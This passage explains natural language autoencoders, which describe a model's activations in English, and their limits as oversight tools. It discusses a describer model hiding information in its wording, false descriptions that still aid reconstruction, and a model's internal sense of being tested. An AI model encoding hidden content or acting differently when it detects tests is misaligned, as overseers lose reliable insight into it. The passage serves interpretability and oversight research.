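In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into an English description, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. A description that leaves out something important will therefore score badly.

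Many prizewinners in ARC's 2022 contest proposed a reporter of this kind, and ARC's objection to them applies here too. The first model could hide information in its wording, because the score depends on whether the second model can decode a description, not on whether the description is true.

Evidence from these systems fits that concern. Their descriptions include false claims about the text the original model was reading, which can be checked against the text itself. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the rate of such claims doesn't fall during training. A false statement can therefore be compatible with good reconstruction, or even help it.

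*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that a description of a model's internal state can pass researchers' checks and still be wrong. Suppose a description says that the model believes it is being tested. Researchers can check that the underlying state appears when they test the model, and that changing the state changes the model's behavior as expected. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks.

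For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are tests and the same 100 look artificial. "It believes this is a test" and "the prompt looks artificial" are equally useful for recovering the activation, so training doesn't favor the true one. This is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, on a scale small enough for experiments. Researchers could separate the two descriptions by adding tests that look natural and artificial-looking prompts that aren't tests. That works because people understand both descriptions and can construct the missing cases, but nobody would know which cases to construct for a state that matches no human concept.

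In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested these systems on tasks closer to an overseer's job. The tasks were to bring out knowledge the model had not stated, tell whether a hint had misled the model, and detect when the model was silently making something up. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and other changes reduced the number of false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell with longer training. Continuing to train a system to describe activations for another model can therefore make it less useful to a person overseeing the model that produced the activations.
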